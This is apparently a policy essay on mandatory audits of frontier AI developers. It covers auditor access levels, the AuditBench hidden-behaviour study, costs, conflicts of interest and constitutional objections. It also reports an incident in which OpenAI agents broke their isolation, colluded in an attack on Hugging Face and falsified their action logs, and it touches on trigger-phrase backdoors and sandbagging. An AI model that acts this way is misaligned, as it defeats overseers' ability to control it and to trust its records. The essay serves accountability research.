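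A capability score would avoid that error, but it isn't known until the developer has trained and tested the model, and a developer might deliberately test it badly to stay below the threshold. Computing is easier to count in advance. Total spending on AI may be the most practical way to decide which companies need an evaluator, because it includes the experiments and data that a single training run leaves out. The FRONTIER Act already uses this test, but only for companies that have first crossed 10^26 operations. If Congress dropped that condition for the largest spenders, they could not avoid an audit by training more efficiently, and the evaluator could decide which of their models to examine.

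## Whether mandated auditors could do the work

Enough qualified people probably exist to do the yearly compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028, because the audits will cover perhaps ten companies and rely mainly on records. The FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments would be much harder to staff, and some of the methods they need do not exist yet. Developers would choose their own examiners under both measures, an arrangement that has often failed in other industries.

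### What auditors can learn at each level of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than black-box access, which is the ability to send a model questions and read its answers. One problem is that auditors can't try every question, so a model trained to misbehave only when it sees a certain phrase will look safe to an auditor who never types that phrase. White-box access, which includes the model's weights and internal activity, gives auditors other ways to look for such behavior.

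*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treated black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, because it provides direct evidence of how a system behaves. The Illinois law does not clearly guarantee auditors this access.

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. An auditor might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or retrain the model on new data. Suppose a model gives a correct answer about chemical weapons once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, but the probabilities could reveal that the model can produce it.

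Auditors also need enough time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. The American bills set no minimum testing period.

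More access does not always produce better results. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of an open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. They then had an AI agent investigate each version and make ten guesses. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the model's internals. It had a second AI system write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. One white-box tool, which pushed the model's internal activity toward honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

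To test a chatbot this way, auditors would usually need more access than developers give customers. The investigating agent ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models and sometimes failed to use good evidence, so a human expert might have done better with the same tools. But the experiment suggests that a legal right to the weights doesn't much help an auditor who lacks the skill to use them. The best method also depends on the question. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a white-box test that found substantial bias in models where a black-box test had found little.

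METR's work gives some support for deeper access. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A later project covered several companies' internal use of AI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the depth of access in that project let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

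### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical access and duration | What an audit can find | What it can miss | Cost |
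|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to several versions of a model and some internal information, over weeks or a few months | Dangerous skills that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews, over several months | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
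| 3 | White-box access and authority to examine anything, over several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs, with surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

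In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues thought companies could already undergo level 1 audits and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They did not think levels 3 and 4 were feasible yet. Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that could be paid to do audits, which gives them an interest in creating demand but little reason to list so many things that the cheaper audits would miss.

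By this scale, even a compliance audit needs something close to level 2. The Illinois auditor has to check whether a company followed its own documents, and a level 1 audit relies largely on what the company tells the auditor. The Illinois law provides the records for a level 2 audit but no clear right to interview staff or repeat tests. The FRONTIER Act's access clauses would support level 2, and perhaps parts of level 3.

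Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging a company by its safest product. A developer may have many other models, including internal ones with fewer safeguards and more permissions. Even a thorough audit of OpenAI's public chatbot would not have examined the internal research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's investigation of that attack is the best recent example of what outsiders can learn with unusual access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. OpenAI gave them:

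- more than 70,000 messages and files that its agents had posted on an unauthorized message board;
- about 1,300 records of agents' actions, including their unedited reasoning;
- conversations with nine researchers;
- free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyze the data.

They used this material to work out how roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated, and how some 700 of them joined the attack. Most of these agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. Nobody could have learned this by using OpenAI's public products. OpenAI published its own report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* observed that OpenAI's report contained almost none of the agents' actual reasoning.

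The investigators also checked whether they had been given enough data. On their first two visits, they had only about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed this out, OpenAI provided a much broader set. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked in their records for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors could use the same method to detect missing records.

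Even complete records may not be accurate. Over 7% of the agent records contained entries the agents had falsified, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The experiments were small, and the false entries were easy to spot. But auditors who rely on a developer's records may have to consider whether its AI systems have altered them, even if the company is honest.

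There was also a lot that the investigators could not check:

- They could not question the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either.
- They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems themselves.
- OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, although agents had used unauthorized message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after July 13.
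- The agreed questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

The last limit matters most for comparing this investigation with a mandatory audit. OpenAI (2026) promised more monitoring of its models' reasoning and a centralized process for responding to incidents, but METR could not assess whether these measures would work. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have to assess that. An Illinois auditor would check whether OpenAI carried out any such measures in its framework.

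The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, often accepted the attacking agents' view of events, and might have misled the investigators in ways they did not notice. They could have reduced this risk by using a model from another company, but a developer might refuse to let a competitor's model read its secrets. Their free model use was worth about $400,000, as much as a level 1 audit, so Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates may be too low for incidents on this scale.

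OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a high-level description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that worry about discouraging future invitations had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, and that the law should require companies to admit investigators after serious incidents.

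The commenter is right about the pressure, but the report was still far more informative than OpenAI's account alone. A legal duty would relieve some of that pressure, because a developer that disliked an auditor's report could replace the auditor but would still have to admit another one.

### How many auditors the laws would need

No government has published a list of the developers covered by these laws. Registration in New York, due by January 1, 2027, may produce the first official count. Until then, an estimate can start with the seven companies whose safety policies Brundage and colleagues compared: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, would make eight. All eight exceed $500 million in yearly revenue once their affiliates are counted, but some may not have trained a model above 10^26 operations. A few Chinese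 developers that do business in the United States might also qualify. A reasonable estimate is therefore five to twelve companies under the state laws and about five in the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

The supply of specialists is small. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but as a British government body it is unlikely to perform audits for Illinois.

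Suppose ten companies each need a level 2 audit costing $1 million, and an auditor costs $250,000 a year, including overhead. Each audit would pay for four auditors for a year, so the ten audits would need 40. METR and Apollo Research together employed about that many people at the low end of those estimates, so they could not take on all the audits without giving up most of their current work. METR also took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, so it may not want to become a commercial auditor.

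A compliance audit needs only a few specialists in AI safety to examine the model tests, because accountants, lawyers and cybersecurity auditors can check approvals, interview managers and trace records. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of partnership, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole report. They also suggest training academic researchers to do some of the work. Illinois allowed almost 18 months between the law's signing and the start of the audit duty, which should be enough time to form such teams but probably not to train many new experts.

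The FRONTIER Act's assessments would put more strain on the supply of qualified people. An IVO's continuing assessment of a top-tier developer resembles level 3. At $4 million per company per year, assessing five companies would cost $20 million a year and pay for 80 people. They would need much deeper technical skills, and the companies they assess could offer many of them higher salaries. If the law required more assessments than qualified people could do well, IVOs would be tempted to do them less thoroughly.

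Cost is a smaller obstacle for companies this large. But the maximum Illinois fine for a first failure to have an audit is $1 million. If an audit costs that much, a developer concerned only with expense would lose nothing by skipping its first one. The higher fines for later violations give it a stronger reason to comply.

### Auditors whom developers choose and pay

Financial auditing has long had the same conflict of interest as the Illinois audits. According to Brundage and colleagues, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen would have risked losing both fees by exposing Enron's accounting. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress restricted the consulting that firms could sell to their audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Companies still pay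 their auditors, though, and the board's inspections still find careless work and too much box-checking.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a more recent comparison, requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Large accounting firms did most of the first audits, and the platforms published the reports in late 2024. Several reports found that a platform had failed to meet particular obligations, so auditors do sometimes criticize the clients who pay them. The reports can't show how often the auditors overlooked or softened a problem.

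The European law has stricter independence rules than the Illinois law. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell them for 12 months afterward. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The Illinois law bans financial interests and result-based fees, but it has no waiting period, no limit on how long an auditor can keep a client, and no body that inspects auditors' work.

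The FRONTIER Act goes further by requiring IVOs to have a license and follow rules on disclosing their funding. These requirements would help the government remove a bad assessor, but IVOs would still have very few clients. In some other fields, auditors treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their income as a threat to their independence. If an IVO worked only for the five companies in the top tier and charged them equally, each would provide 20% of its income. Germer (2026) similarly objected in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the bill lacks truly independent verification.

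The most direct remedy is for the government to assign private auditors and pay them from a common fund, but none of the bills does this. Brundage and colleagues consider it essential at level 3 that the money come from a source other than the audited company. They list options including an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator and payment by insurers, but think there is too little evidence to choose one.

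The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of the auditors' readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

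The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. Measuring smoke against a legal limit is also much simpler than judging an AI model's safeguards. Still, the same reason to expect an improvement applies to AI auditors, who can be more honest when the company cannot replace them.

A similar system for AI would be cheap. Ten developers each paying $1 million a year would raise $10 million. A regulator could then assign each developer an approved auditor. Purely random assignment might give a developer an auditor without the right skills, or one that also worked for a competitor. The regulator could avoid these problems by choosing from a shortlist and letting the developer object to a specific conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act's closest equivalent is the Under Secretary's power to order an additional assessment.

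### Constitutional objections to compulsory access

Developers could challenge an audit law as a taking of trade secrets, compelled speech or an unreasonable search. No court appears to have ruled on these objections to a frontier AI audit requirement. In December 2025, xAI made the takings and compelled speech arguments in a lawsuit against California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

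The trade-secret objection rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, and that the government could owe Monsanto compensation for disclosing pesticide data it had promised to keep confidential. But the government owed nothing for data Monsanto had submitted knowing the government might disclose it, because the company received permission to sell its product in return. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have allowed the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

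Private audits are fairly safe from this objection. The auditor must keep the developer's secrets confidential, and the developer can redact them from the published report, so the secrets keep their value. S. 2938 is more vulnerable because it would let the government demand model weights and has no confidentiality rules. The government could argue, as in *Monsanto*, that handing over the weights is a condition of selling the product. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling raisins was not a special government benefit that growers could be made to exchange for their property. Developers could make the same argument about selling AI.

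The compelled-speech objection applies more to publishing audit reports than to letting auditors in. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has wide latitude to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. But in 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California blocked two of the state's disclosure requirements because it thought they probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. The requirement in *X Corp. v. Bonta* made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, and the one in *NetChoice v. Bonta* made online services report how they might harm children.

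Illinois can reply that whether a company ran a promised test is a question of fact, and that the opinions in the report belong to the auditor. The California decisions also don't bind courts in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act is harder to defend, because the developer would have to publish an IVO's view on whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, which is plainly a judgment. Congress could reduce the problem by having the government publish the reports instead.

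The search objection is strongest against government testers. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that punished hotel owners for refusing to show police their guest records on the spot. It held that owners must first have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. S. 2938 offers no such review, and its fines start at $1 million a day. The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, but AI development would not obviously qualify.

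The Fourth Amendment may apply even when the auditors are private. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests by private railroads because the government had encouraged the testing, though it upheld the tests as reasonable. A court would probably also find a yearly audit of safety records reasonable, particularly if the developer could contest a request before being fined. A quick review by a neutral official would therefore make these laws easier to defend in court, as well as settle disputes over access.

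### Whether audits change developers' behavior

Outside reviews of frontier developers have led to some changes. METR (2025) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. The revisions improved the report but did not necessarily improve Anthropic's models. That same year, OpenAI said it had fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them from CAISI.

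Both companies had invited the reviewers and were free to ignore them, so these examples are weak evidence of how a developer would respond to an auditor it admits only because the law requires it. Such a developer might fix problems before the auditor arrives, or just improve its paperwork. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence that mandatory audits can change what companies do, but its results depended on auditors the companies had not chosen and a regulator that could punish pollution.

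Illinois should eventually provide more direct evidence. Readers may be able to compare the first two years' published reports to see whether a developer acted on its auditor's recommendations, unless the developer has redacted them.
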